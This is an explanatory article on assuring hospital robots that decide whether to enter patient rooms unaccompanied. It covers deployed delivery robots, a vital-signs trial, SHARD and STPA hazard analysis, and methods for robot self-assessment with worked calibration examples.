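# Assuring hospital robots that decide whether to enter a patient room alone

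## What hospital assistant robots do and what entering a room alone involves

Hospital assistant robots run errands for nurses and support staff. They carry medicines, laboratory samples, linen and meals, and a few guide visitors or take simple measurements. Most look like a cart or a cabinet on wheels, and some have one or two arms for pressing lift buttons and picking up supplies. They steer themselves and work almost entirely in corridors, lifts and store rooms.

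Hospitals have mostly kept robots at the door of patient rooms, where a member of staff takes over. A robot makes an *unaccompanied entry* when it enters a patient room with no member of staff beside it, even if someone is watching over a video link. Some robots may soon judge for themselves whether they can manage this in a particular room. How far a hospital should rely on that judgement depends partly on what the robots do today and how close they already come to patients.

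### The robots now at work

TUG, a self-driving cart, has the longest record of hospital work, which its maker, ST Engineering Aethon, dates to 2004. Parkview (2024) counted 41,510 TUG deliveries at its medical center in Fort Wayne, Indiana, in 2023, or about 114 a day. The hospital group Mercy tells patients in *TUG Autonomous Mobile Robots* that the carts use halls and elevators but do not enter patient rooms. At Mercy Hospital St. Louis, which has 24 TUGs, a "patient ambassador" takes each meal tray from the cart to the patient, according to Berger's *High-Tech TUG Robots at Mercy Hospital St. Louis Help Nurses*. Other hospitals may have a different rule about whether the carts can enter rooms.

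Moxi, a one-armed robot from Diligent Robotics, works in a similar way. Serve Robotics (2026), which was then buying the company, reported a fleet of nearly 100 robots in over 25 hospital facilities and more than 1.25 million deliveries. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, told IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that Moxi brought items to just outside patient rooms. About half of the first hospitals already had a drawer there for the robot to fill, and the company installed something like a mailbox at some of the others. In 2023, a Spokane hospital also said that Moxi stayed outside patient rooms, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Deaconess rolls out nurse robots amid staff shortages*, and Seattle Met (2023) said the same. It is less clear whether this was still true in 2026. CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* describes Moxi stopping "by a patient's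 room" in Los Angeles to drop off toiletries and collect samples, which could mean that it stops outside or goes in.

Diligent began rolling out a second version of Moxi in August 2026. Diligent Robotics (2026) advertises 10 to 15 times faster perception, up to 18 hours of work a day and better handling of "edge cases" (unusual situations). The announcement covers hallways, doors and lifts, but not room entry. Delivery totals also do not show how well a robot suits a given building. For *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi. Five confirmed that they still ran it, and the rest did not reply. A nurse at one hospital that had dropped Moxi recalled that it had needed a human handler.

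Nurabot comes closer to the patient. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, built it with Kawasaki Heavy Industries. It has two grasping arms, a cargo compartment and self-driving functions (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). In May 2025 Shu-Fang Liu, deputy director of nursing at Taichung Veterans General Hospital, told NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computing hardware, that one ward was using Nurabot to take wound-care kits and health leaflets to patients' bedsides. The hospital had first built a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of a nursing station and ward, where the robot practised its routes. Foxconn's estimate that Nurabot can cut nurses' workload by up to 30% is not a trial result. Liu did not mention how often deliveries failed or whether a nurse walked alongside.

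The Taichung trial ended in 2025 and Foxconn has since moved into more hospitals, according to udn's *AI機器人護理師走入病房 掀醫療革命*, a Taiwanese news report from July 2026. One of them, Taipei Veterans General Hospital, signed a letter of intent with Foxconn in October 2025 and presented a chemotherapy delivery system about a year later. According to udn's *鴻海攜手臺北榮總打造智慧醫療新場域 AI 化療自動化系統正式亮相*, Nurabot handles the final handover there. A biometric check links the patient's identity, the medical order and a nurse's confirmation, so a nurse remains part of the procedure for these dangerous drugs.

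According to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, the German firm Neura Robotics launched a healthcare unit on September 30, 2026, starting with a robot that moves empty hospital beds. Neura projects that one robot can free more than 1,300 staff hours a year. Because the beds are empty, moving them doesn't risk hurting a patient in the bed. Neura's candidate for patient rooms is MiPA, a general-purpose assistant. NEURA Robotics' brochure *NEURA MiPA 2025 Gen3* (2025) offers it to factories, shops and homes as well as to healthcare, and calls it "fully autonomous", with path planning and obstacle avoidance. This list of features is not evidence of how MiPA performs beside an occupied bed.

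Smaller projects already have robots working close to patients. An Italian hospital has a 1.2-metre robot that can bring a patient a bottle of water or stand in for a doctor working remotely, according to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026). The vendor Sigma's page *HEALTHCARE* describes a robot in a Taiwanese care home that takes overnight measurements at 40 beds in two hours, "over 80%" of them automatically, which leaves up to a fifth for somebody else to finish.

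### A trial with patients whom staff have reason to avoid

Patients treated with radioactive iodine (iodine-131), usually for thyroid cancer, give off radiation that is hazardous to staff, so nurses put on protective clothing and keep their visits short. Li, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of mobile robots collecting vital signs and radiation dose rate*, tested a robot on 72 such patients in isolation wards at three centres in Shanghai and Wuhan between April and September 2018. The robot carried a blood-pressure monitor, an infrared thermometer and a radiation meter, and had passed inspection at Shanghai's medical device testing institute. Each patient had every measurement taken twice, once by the robot and once with conventional instruments, with the order of the two methods randomised.

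The robot obtained blood pressure, radiation and temperature readings from all 72 patients. It got the blood pressure and radiation readings on the first attempt in every patient, while the conventional instruments did so in 68 patients for blood pressure and 71 for radiation. The robot needed a second or third attempt to take the temperature of six patients, and the ordinary thermometer did no better. Overall, 71 patients were satisfied with the robot and 67 with the usual method.

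In Li and colleagues' table, the robot's readings were lower on average by 0.15 °C for temperature, 1.4 mmHg for diastolic blood pressure and 19.7 microsieverts an hour for radiation. All three differences are significant by the threshold the researchers had set, although they write that the two sets of readings did not differ significantly. Only the systolic difference, 1.2 mmHg, is not significant. The agreement is still good, with a relative deviation of 6.3% at most.

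The researchers saw none of the faults they watched for, which included failing to reach the right place, colliding with something, driving off before a measurement had finished and squeezing the patient's arm too hard. Twelve patients had 13 adverse events, none serious, and the researchers attributed none to the robot. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 72 patients, the true rate of robot-related events could still be as high as about 4% of patients (the upper 95% confidence limit).

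The bigger limitation is that Li and colleagues excluded people with cognitive impairment, mania, poor hearing, poor sight, serious infections or aggressive behaviour, and their oldest participant was 60. A trial of an "E-Nursing Assistant" listed in Veeva's registry similarly excludes patients who are unconscious or cannot communicate, and it limits the robot to tasks "that do not involve patient safety". So hospitals can learn least from these trials about the patients most likely to give a robot trouble. Li and colleagues also did not report where the observers stood or whether anyone steered the robot. Their trial supports having robots measure vital signs in cooperative adults, but it is not evidence about robots entering rooms unaccompanied.

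### Why a room is harder than a corridor

Although Thomaz describes corridors as full of fast-moving people, doors and carts in tight spaces, a robot there can handle most surprises by stopping and letting people walk round it. But stopping beside a bed can itself do harm, because the robot may block a nurse's access to the patient or the patient's way to the toilet.

The robot also has to avoid whatever is attached to the patient. Dana Oswald, a nurse on a surgical floor in Spokane, told The Spokesman-Review about patients with "drains and tubes, IVs and oxygen". A thin, clear tube is hard for a camera or laser scanner to detect, and the robot's wheel or arm could snag one and pull it from the patient's body.

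The other difficulties are inferred from ordinary ward life, not from robot trials. A confused patient may grab the robot, or lean on it to stand up and find that it rolls. Someone who has fallen may be lying on what the robot's map shows as open floor. Visitors move chairs and leave bags by the bed. A drawn curtain hides what is behind it and looks like a wall to some sensors. A robot could often push through it easily, but might then point a camera at someone who is undressing. Isolation rules raise a problem that better dexterity would not solve, because wheels and grippers can carry infection from one room to the next. Berger reports that TUGs clear the area in an emergency, but a small room may have only one way out, and the resuscitation team will be coming in through it.

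Staff who run errands to a patient's room can also check on the patient. Ross Koppel, who studies medical informatics at the University of Pennsylvania, told Proof News that a nurse passing by can see a patient struggling, hear someone gasping or spot a dangerous reading on a monitor. A robot can place the kit on the table correctly and still miss all of these signs.

### Permission set by people, decisions made by the robot

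A hospital can control where a robot goes in two ways. People can decide in advance and give the robot a map of allowed areas, or the robot can examine the room in front of it and work out whether it can do the job there. A map is predictable and easy to audit, but it doesn't show recent changes to a room, such as a drip stand left by the bed that morning.

The makers and operators of deployed robots document where the robots are permitted to go. According to Berger, the hospital supplies a floor plan for TUG, and Aethon's staff take a mapping robot around the hallways and passages that the carts will use, then program the result into each TUG. At the Spokane hospital, staff mapped Moxi's destinations and marked the exact spot where it stops. Sigma's care-home robot visits the beds that staff have ticked on a screen.

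Within those limits, the robots make small decisions. A TUG waits for a person to pass and drives around a stationary object. Moxi learns what sensor readings to expect from a successful grasp, so it can detect a failed one and try again, but only after the failure. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* mentions a function closer to an entry decision. Moxi can use a regularly updated health report to verify that the sign outside a room matches the patient's current status. This check happens at the door, but it concerns the patient rather than the robot's chance of success.

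None of the makers and hospitals named here describes a product that rates its own ability room by room, or publishes such ratings. They publish totals and averages. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026), for example, reports a 99.8% success rate for a delivery robot that made 50 deliveries a day in a 2025 hospital pilot. That is about one failure every ten days, but the article doesn't indicate which deliveries fail. A company could have a self-rating function and keep it private. Diligent says that Moxi 2.0 resolves more situations independently, but doesn't explain how the robot determines which ones it can resolve.

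### The wound-care robot and the terms it needs

In this example, a nurse asks a wheeled robot with one arm for a sealed wound-care kit. The robot has to collect the kit, drive to the patient's room, go in, put the kit on the bedside table and leave. The errand comes from the Taichung ward, but the robot and its numbers are invented.

Its *competence* is how reliably it completes a stated task, to a stated standard, under stated room conditions. For the delivery, the standard might be that the kit ends up sealed on the right table, with no help and no contact with any person, tube or device. The conditions might be an open curtain, a clear table and a patient lying in bed. If the robot meets the standard in 190 of 200 such runs, its measured competence is 95%, but that figure is little guide to how it would perform with the curtain drawn. Measured competence depends just as much on the standard.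 In the iodine trial, the robot's temperature readings succeeded in 100% of patients counting repeat attempts, and in 91.7% counting only the first.

*Self-assessment* is the robot's own estimate of its competence at a given task in a given room. It might put its chance of success at 96% in one room and 60% in the next, where a visitor's chair stands in front of the table. Either estimate can be wrong. The *entry decision* (enter alone, call staff or refuse) combines the estimate with fixed rules, which can override a high estimate. For example, if the hospital bars robots from isolation rooms, the robot must not enter one even for an easy delivery.

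The robot can make two kinds of error. In a *false clearance*, it judges that it can manage alone and then fails. For example, it enters the room relying on its 96%, and its arm catches an infusion line or merely knocks the kit to the floor. The robot has overstated its ability in both cases, although the harm is very different. In an *unnecessary call*, it asks for help or refuses when it would have succeeded. A nurse might walk the length of the ward and find that the table is clear and the patient is asleep, which uses up staff time the robot was supposed to save. Unnecessary calls are also harder to count than false clearances, because nobody sees whether the robot would have succeeded.

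How much harm a false clearance does depends on who is supervising. A nurse *beside the robot* can hold a tube out of the way or steady a patient. A *remote* supervisor watches from elsewhere. Diligent's support staff in Texas can look through Moxi's camera, and employees at a California hospital monitor TUGs on iPads, according to Scripps. Depending on the system, a remote supervisor may be able to stop the robot, steer it or phone the ward, but cannot touch anything in the room. Remote supervision also needs a working connection. According to Diligent Robotics, Moxi 2.0 can finish a job without Wi-Fi, with a cellular network as fallback. This is useful for deliveries, but a robot built this way could keep working after its supervisor's video froze. With *no* supervision, staff learn of a problem from an alarm, from the patient or on their next visit.

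Entry counts as unaccompanied whether a remote operator supervises the robot or no one does, but competence measured under one condition does not apply to the other. If a remote operator intervenes to save one delivery in ten and the interventions go unrecorded, a robot that scores 95% under supervision might score only about 85% on its own.

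## Setting out the rooms, the tasks and the possible harms

The assurance team's first job is to write down what the robot must be able to do, because the hospital can't test its competence without that. The team is made up of the engineers, nurses and safety specialists who judge whether the robot is fit for a particular ward. They start from the nurse's request, "deliver a kit to the bedside", and turn it into a list of acceptable rooms and a standard for success. Then they look for ways the delivery could hurt or upset someone.

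### Operating conditions

The robot's *operating conditions* are the written list of rooms, tasks, patients, times and equipment states for which the hospital approves it. Developers of self-driving vehicles already work with such lists. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines an operational design domain as the part of a vehicle's surroundings in which its engineers have designed it to operate safely. Engineers specify this domain through statements about attributes, and they can take the attributes from a standard such as ISO 34503. A hospital team can describe a patient room in the same way. A first draft for the wound-care robot might look like this, with illustrative figures:

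| Attribute | Permitted condition | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Door | Open, with 90 cm of clear width | Robot's laser scanner |
| Floor | Dry, with no cables or bags on the route | Robot's cameras |
| Bed position | In its marked place, with a metre free on the table side | Scanner, compared with the map |
| Equipment | No line or tube between the robot and the table | Nurse, then cameras |
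| Patient state | Awake, in bed, not confused, has agreed to robot visits | Nurse and patient record |
| People present | No more than one visitor, seated | Cameras |
| Infection status | No isolation precautions | Patient record and door sign |
| Time of day | 08:00 to 20:00, outside ward rounds | Robot's clock |

Even if each of the eight attributes could take only two values, there would be 256 different rooms, so 200 test runs could not cover them all. A strict list of the conditions in which a robot may enter keeps testing manageable, but a robot limited to tidy rooms with patients who are awake will leave much of the work to nurses.

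The last column is there because a condition gives no protection if nobody can check it. "Awake" can be hard to check. Benali and Caleb-Solly (2024), in *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World*, filmed scenarios in which an assistive robot gets stuck. In one, the robot speaks to a person who is facing away and does not answer. The person might be asleep, in which case the robot should probably come back later, or might have lost consciousness. The robot would need more data to tell which, and checking could wake a sleeping patient. In the film it goes away after a while, which would be a serious mistake if the person had collapsed. So the wound-care team should also write down what the robot does when it can't establish a condition. In this case, it should tell the nurse that the patient did not respond.

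Conditions can also change once the robot is inside, for example if a visitor stands up or the patient starts getting out of bed. For each row, the team has to decide whether the robot should carry on, wait, withdraw or call someone.

### What counts as success

The delivery standard already requires the robot to place a sealed kit on the right table without help and without touching any person, tube or device. The team might also require that the correct kit arrives within ten minutes of the request, that the robot doesn't block anyone's way and leaves the room afterwards, and that the patient shows no distress.

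Whether the robot has the correct item needs a separate check. In another of Benali and Caleb-Solly's scenarios, the robot goes to fetch medicine, finds several boxes in the same place and can't tell which one the person wants. A barcode on the kit would solve most of this problem.

Distress is harder to measure. The team could count a delivery as failed if the patient tells the robot to go away, presses the call button because of it, or later tells a nurse that it was frightening. This would miss patients who keep quiet, so a nurse should also ask a sample of them afterwards whether the robot distressed them.

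*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) rates the possible harms from MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. The scale runs from "High" through "Medium" and "Low" to "Annoyance", which is the only level for non-physical harm and covers delays, frustration and mild anxiety. The researchers acknowledge that this is too narrow, since a robot can also cause deep distress or violate someone's privacy and dignity, and small irritations can build up. The wound-care team should therefore rate non-physical harm on the full scale. For example, "Annoyance" would understate the harm if a robot pointed its camera at someone undressing, even though nobody was injured.

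### SHARD: checking each step of the job

MammoBot is for people who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions a mammogram requires. Radiographers can't hold these patients in place because of the radiation. The robot has closer physical contact with patients than a delivery robot should ever have, and a radiographer supervises it throughout. It is still a useful example because its patients are vulnerable and will be unfamiliar with the machine.

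Stefanakos and colleagues first mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with lived experience, and consulted the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. The resulting flowchart has eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient, with decision points such as "Patient OK?" between them. They used this to write 19 requirements for the robot, and then analysed the hazards using two methods.

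One was SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which adapts a brainstorming technique that engineers developed in the 1960s. Analysts take each step in the flowchart and apply five guide words to it. Suppose that the wound-care robot's camera software has to send its planning software the message "table clear":

- *Omission:* the message never arrives, and the robot waits beside the bed holding the kit.
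- *Commission:* the software sends the message when it should not, for example after looking at a shelf in the corridor.
- *Early:* the message arrives while a nurse is still laying out instruments on the table.
- *Late:* the message arrives after a visitor has put down a cup of tea.
- *Value:* the message is wrong, because the camera has missed a glass of water.

For each deviation, the analysts record the possible causes, the effects, anything that would detect or contain the problem, a recommended design change and a hazard level. Stefanakos and colleagues skipped "early" and "late" for purely logical decisions, because there they usually amount to a missing or wrong answer.

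Their table lists 77 deviations, and they generally rated the "early" ones as more serious than the "late" ones. They rated seven of the 12 early deviations High, including moving the arms before the checks are complete and releasing a patient who is not yet stable. They rated ten of the 14 late deviations as annoyances and only two as High: slow detection of a fault and a slow response to a request to stop. These ratings are expert judgements, not injury statistics, but they suggest that the wound-care robot should also, by default, take its time before acting and respond immediately when someone tells it to stop.

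### STPA: finding actions that are unsafe in context

SHARD works well for steps that go wrong, but it is less suited to accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. Sorokoletova and Iocchi (2024), in *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning*, found such an accident when they tested a bedside robot's navigation software in simulation. The robot was in a corridor too narrow for it to pass a person, who walked towards it without stopping. They collided every time. No component had broken, but the software could switch into a mode for backing out of the way only after the person had stopped. The researchers consider the collision the fault of the person, who might be looking at a phone, but a nurse running to an emergency might not stop either.

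STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is meant to find such problems. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst surroundings. Reversing each hazard gives a safety constraint: "the robot touches a tube" becomes "the robot must not touch any tube".
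2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. They examine each command, or *control action*. It can be unsafe to give it, unsafe not to give it, unsafe to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or unsafe to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They work out why each unsafe action might happen, and how a safe command might still fail because nothing carries it out properly.

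Stefanakos and colleagues applied STPA only to the people around MammoBot. They found 35 unsafe actions by radiographers and patients, and rated 19 of them High. For instance, a radiographer might accept the patient's posture before the patient is still, or a patient might move away before the arms are back in a safe position. The researchers also listed seven errors that could occur at any stage, including too much trust in the automation.

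The two analyses led them to tighten all 19 original requirements and add eight. Several of the requirements would suit a delivery robot with little change. After an interruption or an unexpected movement, MammoBot must recheck the patient's posture and readiness and its own planned movement before it resumes. It must show when an automated judgement is still provisional. A request to pause or stop must work whatever the screen is doing. Under the rule on interruptions, the wound-care robot would have to reassess the room if a nurse had asked it to wait outside.

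Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a model of the procedure and from expert opinion, and have not yet tested the revised requirements with patients. Their study shows how a team can turn a flowchart into specific requirements, but it doesn't establish that a robot built to those requirements would be safe.

### Applying STPA to the entry decision

For the wound-care robot, the controller to examine is the robot's own entry software. It can command the robot to enter, stop or leave, and it can call staff. It gets information from the sensors, the patient record and the nurse, who can also cancel the job. The team might list five hazards:

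- H1: the robot touches a person, tube or device, or gives way under someone who is leaning on it.
- H2: the robot blocks a route that a patient or member of staff needs.
- H3: a patient goes without a kit and no member of staff knows.
- H4: the robot carries infection between rooms.
- H5: the robot frightens a patient or intrudes on their privacy.

Leveson and Thomas recommend describing each unsafe action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because no designer would include a command that was always unsafe. The entry decision then gives statements like these:

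- **Entering when unable.** The robot enters while an infusion line hangs between it and the table (H1). If it catches the line, this is a false clearance.
- **Not entering when needed.** The robot stays outside while the nurse believes that the kit is on its way (H3). Refusing is usually safe if the nurse finds out about it promptly.
- **Entering at the wrong time.** The robot enters before a nurse has finished washing the patient (H5). Or it assesses the room, waits five minutes and enters too late, when the patient is getting out of bed (H1, H2).
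- **Stopping or leaving at the wrong moment.** The robot stops in the doorway as a resuscitation team arrives (H2), or drives off while the patient is holding its arm for balance (H1).

Calling staff needs the same treatment. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), an STPA of a warning system for sepsis in premature babies includes alarms that are missing, false, late or too frequent. Clinicians can learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. Staff could also start to ignore a robot that asks for help at every second door, and then fail to come when it needs them. Unnecessary calls are therefore a safety problem as well as one of the drawbacks that the hospital weighs when it sets the threshold for entry.

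Leveson and Thomas keep an action on the list even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method and in the worst case the safeguard fails. For example, a remote operator could stop the robot before it reached the infusion line, but the operator's video might have frozen.

The last step is to explain why each unsafe action might happen. The robot might enter despite the infusion line because its camera can't detect clear plastic, because the nurse's confirmation is half an hour old, or because its self-assessment is too optimistic for rooms of this kind. Each cause needs a different remedy, and better self-assessment would fix only the last.

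### A hazard table for the wound-care robot

The team can now combine the results of both methods. The ratings below use MammoBot's scale, extended so that non-physical harm can also be High.

| Cause | Harm | Severity | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses a clear infusion line | Line comes out; bleeding or lost medication | High | Nurse confirms that lines are out of the way; arm stops at a light touch |
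| Patient leans on the robot to stand up | Fall | High | No entry for patients at risk of falling; wheels lock under load |
| Robot stops in the doorway during an emergency | Delayed resuscitation | High | Robot clears the doorway before stopping; staff can push it aside |
| Isolation status changes after the request | Infection spreads to another room | High | Robot checks the record and sign at the door, and refuses if they disagree |
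| Patient is undressing behind a curtain | Loss of privacy, distress | High | Robot announces itself, waits outside and calls staff if the curtain is closed |
| Refusal message does not reach the nurse | Late dressing change | Medium | Nurse must acknowledge the message; robot tries a second channel |
| Robot picks up a similar-looking kit | Delay or wrong dressing | Medium | Barcode check before leaving the store room |
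| Robot calls for help when the table is clear | Interrupted staff, who may start ignoring calls | Annoyance at first, then Medium | Team reviews the number of calls each week |

Listing the safeguards side by side shows where they conflict. Wheels that lock when a patient leans on the robot will also lock when a nurse tries to push it out of the doorway. The robot may need a release handle that staff can find quickly and patients are unlikely to pull. The table has no column for how likely each harm is. The team will need that information for the risk-management process in ISO 14971, a standard for medical devices.

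### What designers overlook on a real ward

A table like this depends on assumptions about what a ward is like. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues, 2026) is based on 53 hours of observation, over 16 sessions, at a large teaching hospital in New England. A mechanical engineer from the team watched nursing staff in an emergency department, intensive care, a general ward and the area where patients prepare for surgery and recover from it. The researchers identified 78 barriers to using robots and other technology, and grouped them into 20 themes.

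Some of the barriers are physical and short-lived. A care assistant changing the rubbish left the full bag on the floor in a doorway. Gloves that had missed the bin were left on the floor. There were spills, some of biological material, and a patient's monitor lines got tangled while a nurse was adjusting the bed. In the recovery area, floor-to-ceiling light panels shone into each patient's bay, and staff sometimes drew the privacy curtains to dim them, so a closed curtain may not mean that a patient is undressing. Under the draft conditions, the robot checks the floor and doorway on arrival, but a bag can appear there while the robot is at the bedside, so it also needs to check its way out.

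Patients' circumstances and wishes can also change quickly. One patient asked for a walking frame and an escort to the toilet, but halfway there wanted a wheelchair. A nurse might truthfully report that a patient is in bed and happy to have the robot visit, but this may no longer be true when the robot arrives.

A scan of the room would miss other barriers. Staff used different names for the same supplies, and some bins in the store room carried only codes such as "A1A1". "Wound-care kit" might mean different things to the nurse and to the person who stocked the shelf. In the emergency department, the Wi-Fi did not reach the corners, which makes the undelivered refusal message in the hazard table quite plausible. Staff heard competing alarms from several devices, and the volume did not always match the urgency, so they could easily miss another beep from a robot.

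The department had also spent $23,000 tethering its cables together to stop nurses from taking them. About two weeks later, someone had cut through many of them with surgical shears. A nurse educator explained that nurses put their patient first, even at the expense of other nurses. Robot designers should expect nurses to work around any safeguard that slows them down. If the robot requires a confirmation before each delivery, busy nurses may start confirming without looking.

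Georgadarellis and colleagues conclude that today's robots are best suited to background tasks, because bedside work involves interruptions and shifting priorities that robots can't yet interpret reliably. This is plausible, but the researchers saw few robots in use and mostly inferred it from the trouble nurses had with other equipment. They left out children and psychiatric patients, and did not include patients' views. They also observed only day shifts, so the study offers little help with writing conditions for night-time deliveries, when wards are darker and more patients are asleep.

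### Hazards that nobody listed

SHARD starts from a flowchart of the job, and STPA from a diagram of who controls what. Analysts can easily miss anything that is in neither. The wound-care flowchart has no step for "a child climbs onto the robot", because that isn't part of delivering a kit.

Dogramadzi (2014) calls such events non-mission interactions, and argues that dealing with them may make up most of what an autonomous mobile robot has to do. Conventional hazard analysis was developed for automatic systems and gives analysts little help in finding them. Harper and Caleb-Solly describe Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, which is meant to provide that help. Analysts using it consider what the robot might meet in its surroundings, whether or not it relates to the task. The CHIRON project used the method for a ceiling-mounted robot that assists frail older people. According to the University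 of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, the team combined it with workshops for hospital and residential care staff to produce safety requirements.

This makes the list longer, but nobody can show that it is complete. According to the University of York's guidance, *1.1 Identifying hazards*, the results depend on how widely the analysts look, how much detail they go into and how experienced their leader is. Two competent teams could therefore produce different tables for the same ward. The wound-care team can add hazards to its table as it discovers them in testing or use, but it could discover some only when someone is injured.

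A catch-all rule could require the robot to stay out and call staff if it meets anything that the operating conditions don't mention. This might help, but only when the robot's software detects that something is unfamiliar. Software with no category for a person lying on the floor may classify the person as a low obstacle and plan a route around them.

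## How a robot estimates whether it can do the job

The wound-care team now has a list of acceptable rooms and a standard for success. The robot still needs a self-assessment for the room in front of it. Researchers have developed four main ways to produce one:

| Approach | What the robot uses | What it works out | How it typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | A camera image, and people's earlier verdicts on similar places | Whether it knows this kind of place and can work there | The room looks familiar but differs in a small, important detail |
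| Assumption checks | Sensor readings, its own plans and records of past runs | How likely it is to finish in time | Nobody wrote a check for the assumption that fails |
| Simulation | A computer model of the robot and its surroundings | How often, or by how much, simulated attempts meet the standard | The model leaves out something in the real room |
| Internal signals | Activity inside the neural network that moves the arm | A chance of success, or a ranking of attempts by risk | The signal reflects something other than success |

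None of the experiments described below took place on a working hospital ward, and many of them used simulated robots.

### What makes an estimate good

A robot's estimates can be good in two separate ways. *Discrimination* is how well they rank deliveries that succeed above deliveries that fail. *Calibration* is how well the stated probabilities match actual success rates. For example, about 90% of the deliveries that the robot rates 90% likely to succeed should do so.

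Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries. It rates five of them at 90%, and four of those succeed. It rates the other five at 60%, and two of those succeed. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0:

| Estimate and outcome | Deliveries | Squared error for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, succeeded | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
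| 90%, failed | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 60%, succeeded | 2 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 60%, failed | 3 | 0.36 | 1.08 |

The total is 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Confident mistakes raise the score a lot. The single failure rated 90% adds as much to the total as 81 successes with the same rating.

*Expected calibration error* measures only calibration. The team groups deliveries with similar estimates and compares each group's average estimate with its success rate. Here the gaps are 10 percentage points (an estimate of 90% against a success rate of 80%) and 20 points (60% against 40%). The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. These two groups are the same size, so it is 0.15.

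To measure discrimination, the team can pair every success with every failure, which gives 24 pairs. The robot rated the success higher in 12 pairs, lower in 2, and the same in 10. Counting each tie as half gives 17 out of 24, an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.71. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

Two other robots could have made quite different estimates for the same ten deliveries:

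| Estimates | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five and 60% for five, as above | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 60% for every delivery | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 95% for the six successes, 85% for the four failures | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The robot that always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate doesn't help in choosing which rooms to enter. The robot in the bottom row ranks the deliveries perfectly but would badly mislead a nurse who believed its "85%". Its problem is easier to fix, because with enough recorded outcomes the team could learn that this robot's "85%" means almost certain failure and relabel it. Relabelling can't help the first robot, because its estimates contain no information about individual rooms. So the team shouldn't rely on a low calibration error unless the robot can also distinguish rooms where it is likely to succeed from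 rooms where it is likely to fail.

### Recognising a familiar place

A robot can start by checking whether it has been somewhere similar before and, if it hasn't, ask a person. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, tried this on camera images a robot had recorded while driving through an office building. The robot's task was to find people.

A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes get similar lists. The software measures the distance *D* between the current list and the nearest one in its memory, and converts it into a familiarity score, exp(−*D*²/*S*²). An exact match scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The researchers used a large collection of photographs of places to set the constant *S*, so that a typical photograph and its nearest match in the collection would score 0.5.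 If the score is below a threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent in this scene and stores the answer with the image. Otherwise it reuses the answer stored with the nearest match.

In the demonstration, the robot started in a corridor with an empty memory, so it had to ask a person whether it could find people there. The person confirmed that it could, since people were standing in plain view. The robot then recognised other stretches of corridor without asking. When it reached a laboratory room, it asked again and learned that it was not competent to find people there, because chairs and desks hid them and many were sitting down. On a second trip along the same route, it needed no help. Burghouts and colleagues don't give a number of trials or an error rate, so the demonstration illustrates the idea without measuring how well it works.

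Another version starts from a written statement, such as "not competent in nature environments", and combines how a place looks with what the words mean. A hospital could write "not competent in isolation rooms", but this would not help if an isolation room looked like every other room on the corridor.

Similar-looking rooms are the main difficulty with using familiarity on a ward. An image of a room with a transparent infusion line across the robot's path could be almost identical to one without it, so the robot would reuse the verdict "competent". The familiarity score also measures how much a room looks like one in memory, not the chance of success, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine deliveries in ten will go well. The method is more useful as a first filter, which could trigger the catch-all rule of staying out and calling staff when the robot meets something new, if the new thing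 is large enough to change the image. Competence-aware systems, which adjust how much a robot does alone, also learn from people's feedback.

### Checking the software's assumptions

All robot software depends on assumptions. The wound-care robot's mapping software might depend on the camera image being current, the lighting being normal and the furniture standing still. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, by Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, proposed assumption-alignment tracking, in which designers list these assumptions and write a small program to check each one. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, developed the method further and tried it on a real robot arm.

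The checks run throughout the task, alongside measures of progress such as speed and distance covered. The software searches its records for past moments when the results were most like the present ones, and works out how much longer than planned the robot took from there. It then predicts:

total time = time so far + planned time remaining × scaling factor

For example, the wound-care robot has ten minutes to deliver a kit. Two minutes have passed, and the rest of its plan should take three more. In the five most similar past cases, the rest of the job took 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 2.0 and 4.0 times as long as planned, which gives predicted totals of 5, 5.3, 5.9, 8 and 14 minutes. Four of the five are within the limit, so the chance of success is 80% if all five count equally, though the real method gives closer matches more weight.

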